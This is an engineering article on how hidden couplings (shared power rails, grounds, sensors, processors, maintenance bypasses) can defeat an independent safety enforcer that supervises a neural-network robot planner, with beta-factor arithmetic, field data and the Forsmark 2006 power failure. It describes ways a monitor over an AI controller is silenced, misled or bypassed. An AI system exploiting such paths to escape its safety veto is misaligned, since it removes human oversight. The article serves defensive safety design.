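# Hidden hardware couplings that defeat an independent safety veto

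## What a software permission loop is and what independence means

A software permission loop is a safety arrangement in which a machine may act only while a separate program, the enforcer, keeps granting it permission. Many times a second, the enforcer compares what the machine is doing or proposes to do with fixed limits, then renews or withholds permission. Engineers use such loops when the main controller is too complicated to verify. In the 1990s, that controller was newly installed factory control software. Today it is often a neural network that steers a robot or vehicle.

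The enforcer's veto is useful only if the problem that calls for it does not also disable it. The enforcer and the machine it supervises may share a power supply, clock, sensor or service port, even when a block diagram shows them as separate boxes. Each of these creates a coupling, which is a physical or logical path, intended or not, by which one component can change the behaviour of another. One overlooked coupling can be enough to defeat a veto that looked independent on the diagram.

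### One cycle on a robot

In one example, a mobile robot carries parts along a factory corridor. A neural network, the planner, chooses its speed and direction. A much smaller program, the enforcer, tracks the distance to obstacles using a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The motor drive sits between the planner and the wheels, and it feeds current to the motors only while it holds an unexpired permission from the enforcer.

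*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a real rover similar to this one, and most of the numbers below come from it. The safety program on that rover commands the motors itself, while this example adds the expiring permission. A cycle takes 100 milliseconds because the lidar delivers about ten scans a second.

1. Read the sensors. A scan contains up to 300,000 points, which the enforcer reduces to three distances: straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side.
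2. Check the limits. Far from any obstacle, the planner's command passes unchanged. Closer in, the enforcer caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1. In the innermost zone it allows no motion at all.
3. Renew or withhold permission. If the robot may move, the enforcer sends the drive a fresh permission, valid for 150 milliseconds (an invented figure). Otherwise it sends nothing.
4. Act on the motors. While the permission lasts, the drive carries out the planner's command within the cap. When it lapses, the drive cuts the current and applies the brakes.

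When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of their moving rover, the safety program triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. A human operator then had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

The 150-millisecond validity period is a compromise. If the enforcer freezes just after a renewal, the robot runs unsupervised until the permission lapses. At the rover's top speed of about 3 metres per second, it travels 45 centimetres before the brakes engage. A validity period shorter than the cycle would halt the robot ten times a second. Extending it to 250 milliseconds would let the robot keep moving despite one lost message, but would increase the distance it could travel unsupervised to 75 centimetres.

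### What happens when the enforcer dies

A simpler design would use a stop command. The robot runs by default, and the enforcer sends a message to halt it. This works as long as the message arrives. If the enforcer's processor freezes or its cable comes loose, no message arrives, and the motor drive can't distinguish this from a clear corridor. The robot therefore keeps running after losing its enforcer, which is called failing open.

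A renewed permission lasts only while messages keep arriving. If the processor freezes or the cable comes loose, the permission runs out and the robot brakes, just as it would after a deliberate refusal. A system that stops when it loses its enforcer is said to fail closed. (Electricians use "open" and "closed" the other way round, since an open switch carries no current.) The drawback is nuisance stops, in which a lost message halts a robot that was in no danger.

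Embedded computers already contain a device that works on this principle, the watchdog, which is a timer that resets or stops a system unless software refreshes it in time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) uses one to restart an entire control computer. Each safety-critical task records when it finished. A monitoring task reads that record and refreshes the watchdog only if the critical task has completed its current round. If the operating system hangs, the monitoring task doesn't run, so the timer expires.

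The watchdog's refresh must depend on the safety task still running. If a background routine refreshed the timer at regular intervals regardless, the watchdog would not time out even long after the safety task had crashed. Similarly, if other code automatically renews the robot's permission, that permission fails open, whatever the design document calls it, because it remains in force after the safety task stops.

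Failing closed is not always safe either. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, point out that stopping can be dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. Nesti and colleagues also tested their design on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep balanced upright. Cutting the motor's current guarantees the fall that the safety system exists to prevent. Machines like these need a competent backup to take over, which is harder to provide than a brake.

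### The Simplex architecture

The standard answer is the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way to upgrade industrial control software while the plant was running. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, and audience members could insert any bugs they liked into the new controller's code.

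Simplex has three parts. A complex controller performs the task and does not have to be verified. A safety controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module monitors the machine's state and selects which controller's output reaches the motors. The safety controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft ground-collision avoidance system whose safety controller is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre. On the corridor robot, where standing still is safe, the safety controller is only a speed cap and a brake, and the enforcer acts as the decision module.

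The guarantee rests on the idea of a recoverable state, one from which the safety controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. For a machine whose behaviour is close to linear, engineers can describe a set of such states with a formula. Let x be the list of numbers that describes the machine's state (for the pendulum, two angles and two angular speeds). A suitable matrix P then defines a region

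x<sup>T</sup>Px < 1,

and within it the safety controller drives the value of x<sup>T</sup>Px down towards zero, the balanced position. The complex controller may do as it pleases inside the region. When the state reaches the boundary, the decision module switches. Nesti and colleagues hand control back to the neural network only once the value has dropped below 0.1, so that the two controllers do not trade places at every wobble.

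Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this rule. A single bad command could carry the pendulum from inside the region to a state beyond recovery before the next check. To close the gap, the decision module has to test the predicted next state instead of the present one. In the version Abdi and colleagues describe, the module assumes that the complex controller acts for one more interval and the safety controller then takes over, and it refuses the command if any state reachable this way breaks a safety limit. If the machine starts in a recoverable state and every step passes the test, it stays recoverable. Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out of their pendulum because time was tight and their estimate of the region was conservative. They never saw the problem in their experiments.

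### What a proof of the code leaves out

Even if engineers have proved the safety controller and the decision module correct, the processor may fail to run them. The proof covers only which outputs the code produces for given inputs. Abdi and colleagues state that the plant stays safe only if both programs execute in every control cycle, and that a fault in the operating system can crash either one.

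Their assumptions are a good guide to what else a proof depends on. They assume that faults elsewhere can stop the safety programs from producing output but cannot alter their logic or output, that faults leave sensor readings intact, and that a restart does not affect commands that have already reached the actuators. For the corridor robot, this means the enforcer has to run, it has to receive true data, and its decision has to reach the motor drive. All three requirements depend on hardware and software outside the verified code.

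Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) explain in *S3A* that all three parts of early Simplex designs were ordinary application programs, so the safety of the whole also depended on the operating system and any middleware, the layer of services between it and the applications. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) note that safety also depended on the microprocessor. Their System-Level Simplex moves the safety controller and decision module to separate hardware.

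The 2025 rover only partly separates its planner from its safety program. Both run on one chip under a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. Each has its own processor cores, memory areas and ports, which removes many couplings, but they still share the chip and the hypervisor. Nesti and colleagues write that outsiders cannot interfere with the safety program, which has no internet access. Their rover experiments tested a sudden obstacle, a planner commanded to drive at full speed into a wall, and a simulated attack that doubled the network's output. These are good tests of whether a working safety program restrains a bad planner, but they offer little evidence about what happens when the safety program itself is impaired.

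### Two ways to lose both

Engineers distinguish two ways a problem can reach both a machine and its safeguard. The definitions in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the ISO 26262 standard for safety in car electronics, apply to the robot with little change.

In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes another to fail. For example, if the planner's software runs out of control and uses all the time on a processor it shares with the enforcer, the enforcer misses its checks.

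A common-cause failure is one event that directly disables two or more components. Suppose a glass door stands across the corridor and the lidar measures the wall behind it. The planner steers for the door and the enforcer approves, because both rely on the same wrong reading. Nesti and colleagues designed their rover with this coupling. Its network steers by the same three distances that the safety monitor checks. They chose lidar for the safety side because it measures distance more accurately than a camera and does not depend on learned software, which is a reasonable trade-off. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), sensors that work on different physical principles can reduce a shared blind spot but not entirely eliminate it.

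The two patterns differ in whether the enforcer would still have failed if the planner had not failed. It would have in the glass door example, but not in the runaway software example. The patterns can also combine. A short circuit in a motor might pull down a power supply that feeds both computers, so that one component's failure becomes the common cause of two more. ISO's definitions allow for this.

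A coupling is a path for either kind of failure, not a failure itself, and it can exist for years without causing harm. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital control systems in nuclear plants, divides every common-cause failure into a failure cause and a coupling factor that lets the cause reach several components. Its coupling factors are broader than physical paths and include a shared design, location or maintenance procedure. Two identical circuit boards with no wire between them are coupled in that sense, because one design error affects both.

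Freedom from interference is the absence of cascading failures from one element to another that could violate a safety requirement. The robot needs it in only one direction. The planner must not be able to bring down the enforcer, but the enforcer is supposed to interfere with the planner. Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference*, an engineering article from a chipmaker, describes complete physical separation, with individually assigned clocks, power supplies and memories, as the most effective remedy inside a chip, though it is also the most expensive.

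Independence also requires that no common cause can make both the planner and the enforcer fail. Even if no planner fault could affect the enforcer, the robot would still drive into the glass door. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* explains that failures are dependent when the probability of both occurring differs from the product of their separate probabilities. One way to estimate the difference is the beta factor, the fraction of one component's failures that engineers assume will also affect its partner.

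Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, describe the usual arrangement. If engineers analyse both kinds of failure and remove the fundamental causes, they may treat the learned component as not safety-related and assign the safety requirements to the monitor instead. A missed coupling therefore weakens the monitor and also removes the justification for exempting the neural network from those requirements.

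### Silenced, misled or bypassed

Couplings differ in what they do to the veto, and an expiring permission helps with some of the results much more than with others.

The enforcer may send nothing because it has lost power, crashed or never got its turn on the processor. A system that stops only on command would then keep running (fail open). The case for requiring renewed permission is that the system would instead stop when the permission expired (fail closed).

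The enforcer may be late or misinformed. Sha and colleagues worried about a faulty program that uses more processor time than expected, and suggested giving the safety unit higher priority. If the delay holds up the renewal, the permission lapses and the robot stops. If the sensor data is delayed by 300 milliseconds, the enforcer still renews the permission on time, but it is judging the corridor as it was when a robot moving at 1 metre per second was 30 centimetres further back. Expiry doesn't protect against late or false sensor data, because the enforcer keeps renewing the permission.

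The enforcer can also be bypassed. It runs on time, with true data, and correctly refuses, but the wheels keep turning, perhaps because the drive accepts commands over a second connection or has a maintenance setting that makes it ignore the expiry. Sha and colleagues require the other programs in a safety unit's module to communicate with the outside through that unit, because otherwise it cannot hold them in a safe state. That rule may also cover their access to devices. Nesti and colleagues follow the same rule on their pendulum, where the neural network's side has no direct access to any hardware in the control loop. A bypass is probably the hardest of these conditions to spot afterwards, because the enforcer's log would show a correct refusal, sent on time.

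## How one shared part changes the odds

Installing a second veto can guard against the failure of the first. Suppose the corridor robot has two relays in series in the motor's power line. Each opens when permission lapses, and either can stop the robot alone. If each would fail to open once in 1,000 attempts, multiplying those rates gives one joint failure in a million, but this calculation is valid only if the failures are independent.

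That multiplication is valid only for independent failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the general rule, which for relays A and B is

Pr(both have failed) = Pr(A has failed) × Pr(B has failed, given that A has).

Multiplying the two separate probabilities is valid only if A's failure makes B's no more likely. But both relays may come from the same bad batch, or an overheated cabinet may have damaged both. If B is stuck in one of every twenty cases in which A is stuck, both fail once in 20,000 attempts. That is 50 times the rate that multiplying the separate probabilities gives.

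### The beta-factor model

K. N. Fleming introduced the most widely used correction in 1975. His model splits the failure rate of one channel (here, one relay and whatever operates it) into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

- λ is the channel's rate of dangerous undetected failures, in failures per hour. These are failures that would prevent a stop and that nothing reveals until someone tests the channel or the robot needs to stop. A relay with its contacts welded shut is an example. A fault that makes permission lapse does not count, because the robot then stops.
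- β, the beta factor, is the fraction of those failures that strike both channels at once.
- T is the number of hours between tests. The model assumes that each test finds every failure and that repair is immediate.

Engineers want to calculate the average probability of failure on demand, PFD<sub>avg</sub>. This is the chance that neither channel works when the robot needs to stop, averaged over the time between tests. The derivation has three steps.

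1. If a part fails at a low rate r, the probability that it has failed by t hours after a test is about rt.
2. Shared failures occur at the rate βλ, so the probability that one has occurred is βλt. This rises in a straight line from zero to βλT, and its average is βλT/2.
3. For the remaining failures, multiplication is valid. The probability that both channels have failed separately is ((1 − β)λt)². The average of t² between 0 and T is T²/3, so this term averages ((1 − β)λT)²/3.

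Adding the two averages gives

PFD<sub>avg</sub> ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

The formula has a 3 where squaring a single channel's average of λT/2 would give a 4, because technicians test both relays on the same day. Both are therefore most likely to be faulty at the same time, just before the next test. Multiplying the two averages would understate the risk by a quarter even if the relays had no shared cause of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, express the same effect as downtime, with a first failure lasting half the test interval on average and a second failure lasting a third of it.

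Now let λ be 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, with a test once a year, or every 8,760 hours. One relay alone would then have a PFD<sub>avg</sub> of 4.4 × 10⁻³. Two relays give these results:

| β | Independent term | Shared term | PFD<sub>avg</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 25% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

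A β of 5% makes the pair more than nine times as likely to fail as it would be with no shared failures. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* (2018), each level is an order of magnitude safer than the one below, so a β of 5% lowers the pair's safety by nearly a whole level.

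### Why better relays barely help

At a β of 5%, the shared term makes up about nine tenths of the total. If the manufacturer halves each relay's independent failures and leaves the shared ones alone, PFD<sub>avg</sub> falls by only 7%, from 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴. Eliminating the independent failures would bring it to 2.19 × 10⁻⁴, and adding a third relay would give the same result to three figures. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the shared term stays the same however many channels there are, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. Halving only the shared failures would bring the total to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

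The same arithmetic applies to a single shared part. Suppose the relays have no common weakness of their own, but one driver circuit operates both, and one fault in that circuit holds both closed. If that fault occurs at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, the circuit is about twenty times as reliable as either relay, but it still adds 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to the probability of failure, as much as the shared term in the 5% row.

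β is a ratio, and this can mislead. When the manufacturer halves the independent failures, β rises from 5% to about 9.5%, although nothing has got worse. Entering the lower λ in the formula and keeping β at 5% would credit the new relays with fewer shared failures too, which may not be true.

### How IEC 61508 sets β

Designers rarely have enough failures of their own to measure β, so the standard provides a checklist for estimating it. Rausand and Lundteigen count 37 questions: 20 about physical design, including separation and diversity, 3 about analysis, 10 about procedures and training, and 4 about the environment. Each "yes" earns points, and the total determines β. Logic units, such as the enforcer's processor, get a value between 0.5% and 5%. Sensors and final elements (the relays or valves that carry out the stop) get between 1% and 10%.

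Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and that the standard does not explain its scores. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, notes that β moves in steps, and that several answers must usually improve before it reaches the next one. This is a more awkward problem for anyone trying to remove couplings, because a designer who separates two relays may see no change in the calculated risk.

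Annex E of the standard's second part sets normative (binding) rules for redundant circuits on a single chip. Analog Devices notes that the annex accepts a β of up to 25%, higher than the 1%, 5% or 10% in the tables for separate equipment. With the failure rate and test interval used above, a β of 25% would make two channels only about four times as good as one.

That comparison is a little unfair to the annex, which sets conditions on the chip as well as allowing for a high β. *Safety microcontrollers growing in popularity* (2012) lists the main ones. It comes from IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, which supported the proposal behind these rules. The channels must occupy physically separate blocks a minimum distance apart. Designers must keep the power supply from influencing the channels, for example by giving each block its own supply. Each channel's self-tests must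 detect at least 60% of failures and respond to overheating from chip defects. Even so, IFA says that conservative safety practice rules out on-chip redundancy where risks are particularly high.

A fixed limit of 25% also ignores how often the chip fails. Kanekawa (2013), in *Potential of Fault-Detection Coverage by means of On-Chip Redundancy*, argues that the limit should depend on the failure rate and on how many shared failures the chip detects. He calculates that a chip with fewer than 400 failures per billion hours can meet the SIL 3 limit with a β above 25%. A quarter of 400 is 100, which is the number of dangerous failures SIL 3 allows per billion hours. His objection is reasonable because the robot's risk depends on how many shared failures occur, whatever fraction of the total they make up.

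Detection can also make a shared fault less dangerous without removing the shared part. *SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) describes a processor in which two cores run the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. A clock or power disturbance could give both cores the same wrong answer, which the comparison would not catch. One core therefore runs two or three clock cycles behind the other, so that a disturbance hits them in different states and causes different errors. The shared fault still spoils the calculation, but the system can detect it and respond.

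An enforcer is often more like a monitor than a duplicate of the circuit it checks, and Annex E gives no guidance on independence between a circuit and the diagnostics on the same chip. Analog Devices reports that some external assessors insist on placing watchdogs and supply monitors off the chip, but it defends on-chip diagnostics. It argues that they usually differ in design from the circuit they check, so they are unlikely to fail in the same way, and that the disturbances that do defeat both, such as electrical interference, power supply problems or heat, would often reach a separate chip too. Analog Devices sells such chips, but its argument does show that a second chip doesn't guarantee a low β. It doesn't show that one chip is enough.

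### What field data show

The nuclear industry has collected data on shared failures the longest. The International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange began in 1994 and, according to Hauge and colleagues, gathers events from nine countries. In *Erfarenheter från International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange-projektet (ICDE)*, a 2008 report for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Lindberg, Johansson and Nyman describe its records on diesel generators, pumps, valves, batteries, circuit breakers and other equipment. Sweden supplied about 8% of the events. They write that dependent failures still dominated many Swedish and international risk analyses, and they cite the 2006 event at the Forsmark nuclear plant as a further reason to study such failures.

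The SINTEF study of industrial safety systems allows a direct comparison with assumed values. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, covering three to four years at each. They worked with site staff to identify similar components that had failed from the same cause at about the same time. The "assumed β" in the table comes from a 2013 industry handbook.

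| Equipment | Devices | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in shared events | Assumed β | Suggested β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 1,120 | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 228 | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 458 | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 2,356 | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 5,921 | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
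| Process transmitters | 1,746 | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

Every suggested value is at least about twice the assumed one, and all of them exceed the 10% ceiling in the IEC checklist. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic.

The exact percentages are much less certain than the direction. The 211 failures in shared events came from only 55 events, and the estimates depend heavily on the counting method. For example, 54 level transmitters failed, 13 of them in three shared events involving nine, two and two devices. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%, which is probably too high because the devices in an event did not necessarily protect the same equipment. Counting each event as a pair gives 13%, which is probably too low. Assuming that the devices belong to groups of nine gives 18%. The sites also differed widely, with estimates for shutdown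 valves ranging from 5% at one installation to 40% at another.

In one event, 11 valves failed to close because someone had installed fail-open valves where the plant needed fail-closed ones. At another site, six fire dampers on the same air inlet failed a test, and the same six failed again two years later without anyone investigating the cause further. Hauge and colleagues found that many of the multiple failures they identified had never been registered as common-cause failures, so a site's records can make its safeguards look more independent than they are.

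In another event, much like the driver-circuit example, several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. One hydraulic unit powered all of them, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. Hauge and colleagues say that reliability calculations should ideally treat such a unit as a separate source of failure. Rausand and Lundteigen call this explicit modelling. Engineers enter each known shared part with its own failure rate and use β for the remaining causes they cannot list.

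The study provides little evidence about enforcers themselves. It left out logic units because the sites did not label those components well enough to track their failures. It also deliberately excluded cascading failures, which are seldom identified in maintenance records and do not fit the available models.

### Where the model breaks down

The beta-factor model describes parts that work until they fail at a random moment, whereas a design error is present from the first day. If the enforcer's code contains a wrong stopping distance, every copy has it, and replacing the hardware does not remove it. How often the error causes harm depends on how often the robot meets the conditions that expose it, not on the hours since the last test. IEC (2010) describes its checklist method as one for hardware-related common-cause failures, and a comment on an Analog Devices blog calls the contribution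 of systematic errors "generally considered unquantifiable".

Field estimates mix the two. Hauge and colleagues attribute 40% to 50% of the shared causes in shutdown valves, blowdown valves and fire dampers to design properties, using weights they describe as subjective. A β from such data therefore includes past mistakes in choosing and designing valves, and cannot be used to predict the next mistake in an enforcer's software.

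A model of identical channels also fits the planner and the enforcer poorly. For unequal channels, Rausand and Lundteigen describe a workaround that uses the geometric mean of the two failure rates, but they warn that it can give unrealistic results when the rates differ greatly. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the enforcer fails once in a million hours. The geometric mean is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, so a β of 5% gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ shared failures an hour. This is impossible because the enforcer's total failure rate is only 10⁻⁶ an hour.

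For a permission loop, the most serious gap is timing. PFD<sub>avg</sub> is an average over time, so it applies only if the need to stop arises at moments unrelated to the enforcer's condition. Suppose that heavy computing by the planner delays the lidar data for a total of one second in every hour. At a random moment, the chance that the enforcer is using old data is 1 in 3,600, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, about the same as for the two relays with a β of 5%. But the planner may compute most heavily when the corridor is crowded, which is also when the robot most often needs to stop. If one necessary stop in ten falls within those seconds, the chance that the enforcer is using old data when the robot needs to stop is 360 times the average. A yearly test in an empty corridor would not reveal this.

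β is still useful for comparing designs despite these objections. If engineers compare two relay layouts with the same failure rate, test interval and checklist, many of the errors affect both results alike, so the ranking is more trustworthy than either figure. Some conclusions also hold even when β is very uncertain. In the worked example, the shared term exceeds the independent one once β passes about 0.6%, so removing a shared cause will do more than buying better relays, whether the true value is 5% or 40%. A coupling that appears under heavy load needs separate treatment. Engineers have to find it through dependent failure analysis, the systematic search for shared causes, and estimate how likely it is when the robot must stop.

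## Shared power supplies

A power rail is a conductor that supplies one voltage to several circuits. When one circuit on a rail draws more current, less voltage reaches the others. On the corridor robot, the planner's current draw could therefore cause the enforcer to lose power, most likely when the planner's computing load is highest.

### How one load lowers another's voltage

Wiring reduces voltage through its resistance, and also through its inductance, which opposes changes in current:

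voltage drop = IR + L·di/dt

- I is the current in amperes, and R is the resistance of the shared path in ohms.
- L is the inductance of the path in henries, and di/dt is the rate at which the current changes, in amperes per second.

Suppose the planner and the enforcer share a 3.3 V rail, with 0.1 ohm of cable, connectors and circuit-board track between the regulator and the point where their supplies split. The planner begins a heavy calculation and draws 5 extra amperes. The voltage at that point falls by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 V, to 2.8 V. A meter at the regulator's output could still read 3.3 V, because the drop occurs downstream of the meter.

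Inductance can cause the same drop in a path with almost no resistance. Ten centimetres of wire has an inductance of roughly 100 nanohenries. If the current rises by the same 5 amperes in a microsecond, the drop is again 0.5 V. The drop lasts only while the current is rising. When the calculation ends and the current falls equally fast, the inductance raises the rail to 3.8 V.

Capacitors beside the processors help with fast changes in current but do little for slow ones. A 100-microfarad capacitor loses only 0.05 V if it supplies 5 amperes for a microsecond. At the same current it would be empty after 66 microseconds, so it could not keep the enforcer powered through a surge lasting a tenth of a second.

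### The robot without its enforcer

A brownout is a partial loss of voltage. Logic circuits may keep running when the voltage is too low and produce wrong results, so many processors have a detector that holds them in reset until the voltage recovers. The enforcer's detector has a threshold of 2.9 V, so the enforcer resets at 2.8 V. Once the voltage recovers, the enforcer takes 0.2 seconds to restart.

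If the robot stops only on command, it fails open and keeps moving while the enforcer is in reset. Even a very brief surge leaves it unsupervised for 0.2 seconds, so at 1.5 metres per second it travels 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 metres. If the surge lasts a full second, the enforcer stays in reset throughout and for 0.2 seconds afterwards, and the robot travels 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 metres.

If the robot instead relies on a permission that lasts 150 milliseconds and is renewed every 100, between 50 and 150 milliseconds remain when the enforcer resets. The robot travels 7.5 to 22.5 centimetres in that time before the brakes engage. For a very short dip, the gain is only 7.5 centimetres in the worst case. The main benefit of failing closed is that the distance stays within this limit however long the enforcer is out of action.

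The drive may share the rail and reset too, in which case it must start up without permission to move. If the enforcer grants permission as soon as it restarts, the planner may resume the same calculation and reset the enforcer again, and the robot would lurch along the corridor. Requiring an operator to acknowledge each stop, as on the 2025 rover, prevents this.

The order in which components react to falling voltage also matters. NI's roboRIO, a controller for competition robots, enters a brownout mode at 7 V by default. Between that threshold and 4.5 V, it stops generating motor-control signals at the end of the cycle in progress and releases its output pins. WPILib's *roboRIO Brownout and Understanding Current Draw* explains that large current draws can lower the battery voltage enough to reset devices, so the controller sheds load to protect itself and components such as the radio. On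 the corridor robot, a drive that cut the motor current at 3.0 V would stop the robot before the enforcer reset at 2.9 V.

This protection is particularly useful because a motor draws the most current when it is starting or stalled. A robot pushing against something it has hit could lower its battery voltage enough to disable the enforcer just when the robot needs to stop.

### Rapid load changes in AI computers

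The 5-ampere step in the example is small for AI hardware. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) measured the current into a graphics processor's motherboard during the training of GPT-2, an early language model. Around checkpoints, when the computer saves its progress, the current swung between nearly zero and 25 to 30 amperes, and some falls took only milliseconds. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour in training runs on thousands of synchronised processors, where power can swing from peak to idle within milliseconds. The researchers built equipment to smooth these swings and tested it on a 10-kilowatt rack prototype.

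Changes on the chip are faster still. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes surges that rise in less than a millisecond and push the voltage on processor core rails above and below its target. It cites recent specifications from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs. These allow a deviation of about 3% either way in prescribed load-step tests, while the robot's rail fell by 15%.

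This research shows that AI workloads in data centres produce steep changes in current. It does not test a safety processor on the same supply as those workloads, so it does not show how often the changes disable a safeguard. Data centre power equipment also differs greatly from a robot's.

Evidence from smaller devices suggests that software changes could create the problem. *Mitigating Compiler Fusion-Induced Power Bursts in Mobile NPU Inference* (2026) studies AI processors in phones. The compiler, which translates a neural network into instructions for the chip, can fuse several operations into one block, and a single fused block may cause the peak in power. A new compiler version could therefore raise the planner's peak current without changing the network, and the enforcer might begin to reset with no change to its own code or circuit board.

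The same dip can affect the planner's answers. *ReVolt* (2026) simulated an AI chip that does part of its computation with analogue signals. On an image-recognition task, accuracy dropped sharply once the voltage fell below a threshold, and designs with finer analogue-to-digital conversion degraded faster. Digital processors may not behave this way, and a simulation of one design is little evidence of how common the problem is. But on a chip of that kind, one dip could make the planner less reliable and reset the enforcer at the same time.

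### Shared ground and overvoltage

Current returns to the supply through a ground conductor, which also has resistance. If 5 amperes flow through 0.1 ohm of shared ground, one end is 0.5 V above the other. Suppose an analogue distance sensor outputs 1 V per metre and is grounded at the higher-voltage end, while the enforcer measures from the lower-voltage end. An obstacle 1 metre away then appears to be 1.5 metres away. The enforcer's own supply is normal, so it does not reset and keeps renewing permission based on a false distance. A digital sensor such as the lidar is less sensitive to small offsets, but a large enough offset can corrupt its messages.

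A power supply's timing can matter as well as its voltage. On Apollo 11, a timing mismatch between two supplies caused a radar interface to burden the guidance computer with false counts.

Overvoltage often follows a sudden drop in load, because the supply takes time to reduce its output. *AI Load Dynamics* notes that the drops in load it measured require fast control of the power supply to prevent overvoltage inside the computer. A processor usually recovers from a brownout by restarting, but overvoltage can permanently damage everything on the rail. Protective circuits prevent this damage by shutting down the supply, which also cuts power to the enforcer. At the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, this kind of shutdown disabled two of the four safety power supplies.

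### Forsmark 1, 25 July 2006

Forsmark 1 had four parallel sets of safety equipment, called trains A, B, C and D. Each had its own pumps, diesel generator and uninterruptible power supply, and any two trains were enough to deal with a disturbance. In an uninterruptible supply, a rectifier converts alternating current to direct current and keeps a battery charged. An inverter then converts the direct current back to alternating current for the instruments. If the incoming power fails, the battery supplies the inverter without interruption.

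The order of events is as follows, with times counted from the short circuit.

1. At 13:20, with the reactor at full power, a switching error during maintenance caused an arc and a short circuit in the 400 kV switchyard outside the plant. KSU (2007), the Swedish nuclear industry's training company, writes that the busbar protection would have isolated the fault in 0.1 seconds if workers had set an interlock correctly. The fault lasted longer.
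2. The voltage at the plant's generators fell to about 50% of normal, and their control systems tried to compensate. When circuit breakers disconnected the plant from the grid, the voltage overshot to about 120%, according to the official event notice hosted by the Laka Foundation. Duchac and Noël (2011), in *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems*, give 118%.
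3. The surge passed through the plant's transformers to all four trains. At 2 seconds, the uninterruptible supplies in trains A and B shut down. Those in C and D kept working.
4. The plant's turbines slowed, and the frequency of their output fell too low. At 24 seconds in trains A and C, and at 37 seconds in B and D, breakers cut the safety equipment off from this failing supply. All four diesel generators started, but only those in C and D connected.
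5. Instruments in trains A and B lost power and their signals fell to zero. At 35 seconds, the protection system responded with a complete shutdown of the reactor.
6. At 22 minutes, the operators restored power to trains A and B by hand. At 45 minutes, they confirmed that the reactor was stable.

The two diesels failed to connect because their tachometers, which measure engine speed, had lost power. A generator may connect only after the control circuit has verified that it is running at the right speed. A task group of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2009) found that each tachometer drew its power from the uninterruptible supply in its own train. With that supply off, the control circuit had no speed reading and did not allow the connection. The task group describes the diesels as running unconnected, while a report by the Swedish nuclear and radiation regulators, *Safety and Radiation Protection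 at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (SKI and SSI, 2007), states that they stopped. In both accounts, trains A and B had no diesel power.

The diesel could not deliver emergency power without the battery-backed supply, although the battery and the diesel looked like two separate sources. One surge disabled that supply in two trains, a common-cause failure, and the loss then cascaded to the diesel within each train.

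The batteries were still working, and equipment that ran on their direct current kept its power. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency task group, the inverters were set to trip at a lower voltage than the battery chargers. If the chargers had tripped first, they would have isolated the inverters from the surge and left them running on battery power.

It is less clear why only two supplies failed. The task group attributes it to chance variation in the protective settings, while KSU suggests that slightly different circuits exposed C and D to a smaller surge. In KTH's *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006), Hans-Peter Nee, a professor of power electronics, considered differences in voltage an unlikely explanation. He put the initial fall at 50% for 300 milliseconds, argued that the supplies should have recognised it and switched to their batteries,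 and wanted to know why only two apparently had. Whatever the cause, the survival of C and D is weak evidence of independence, because the design did not reliably protect them from the same surge.

#### In the control room

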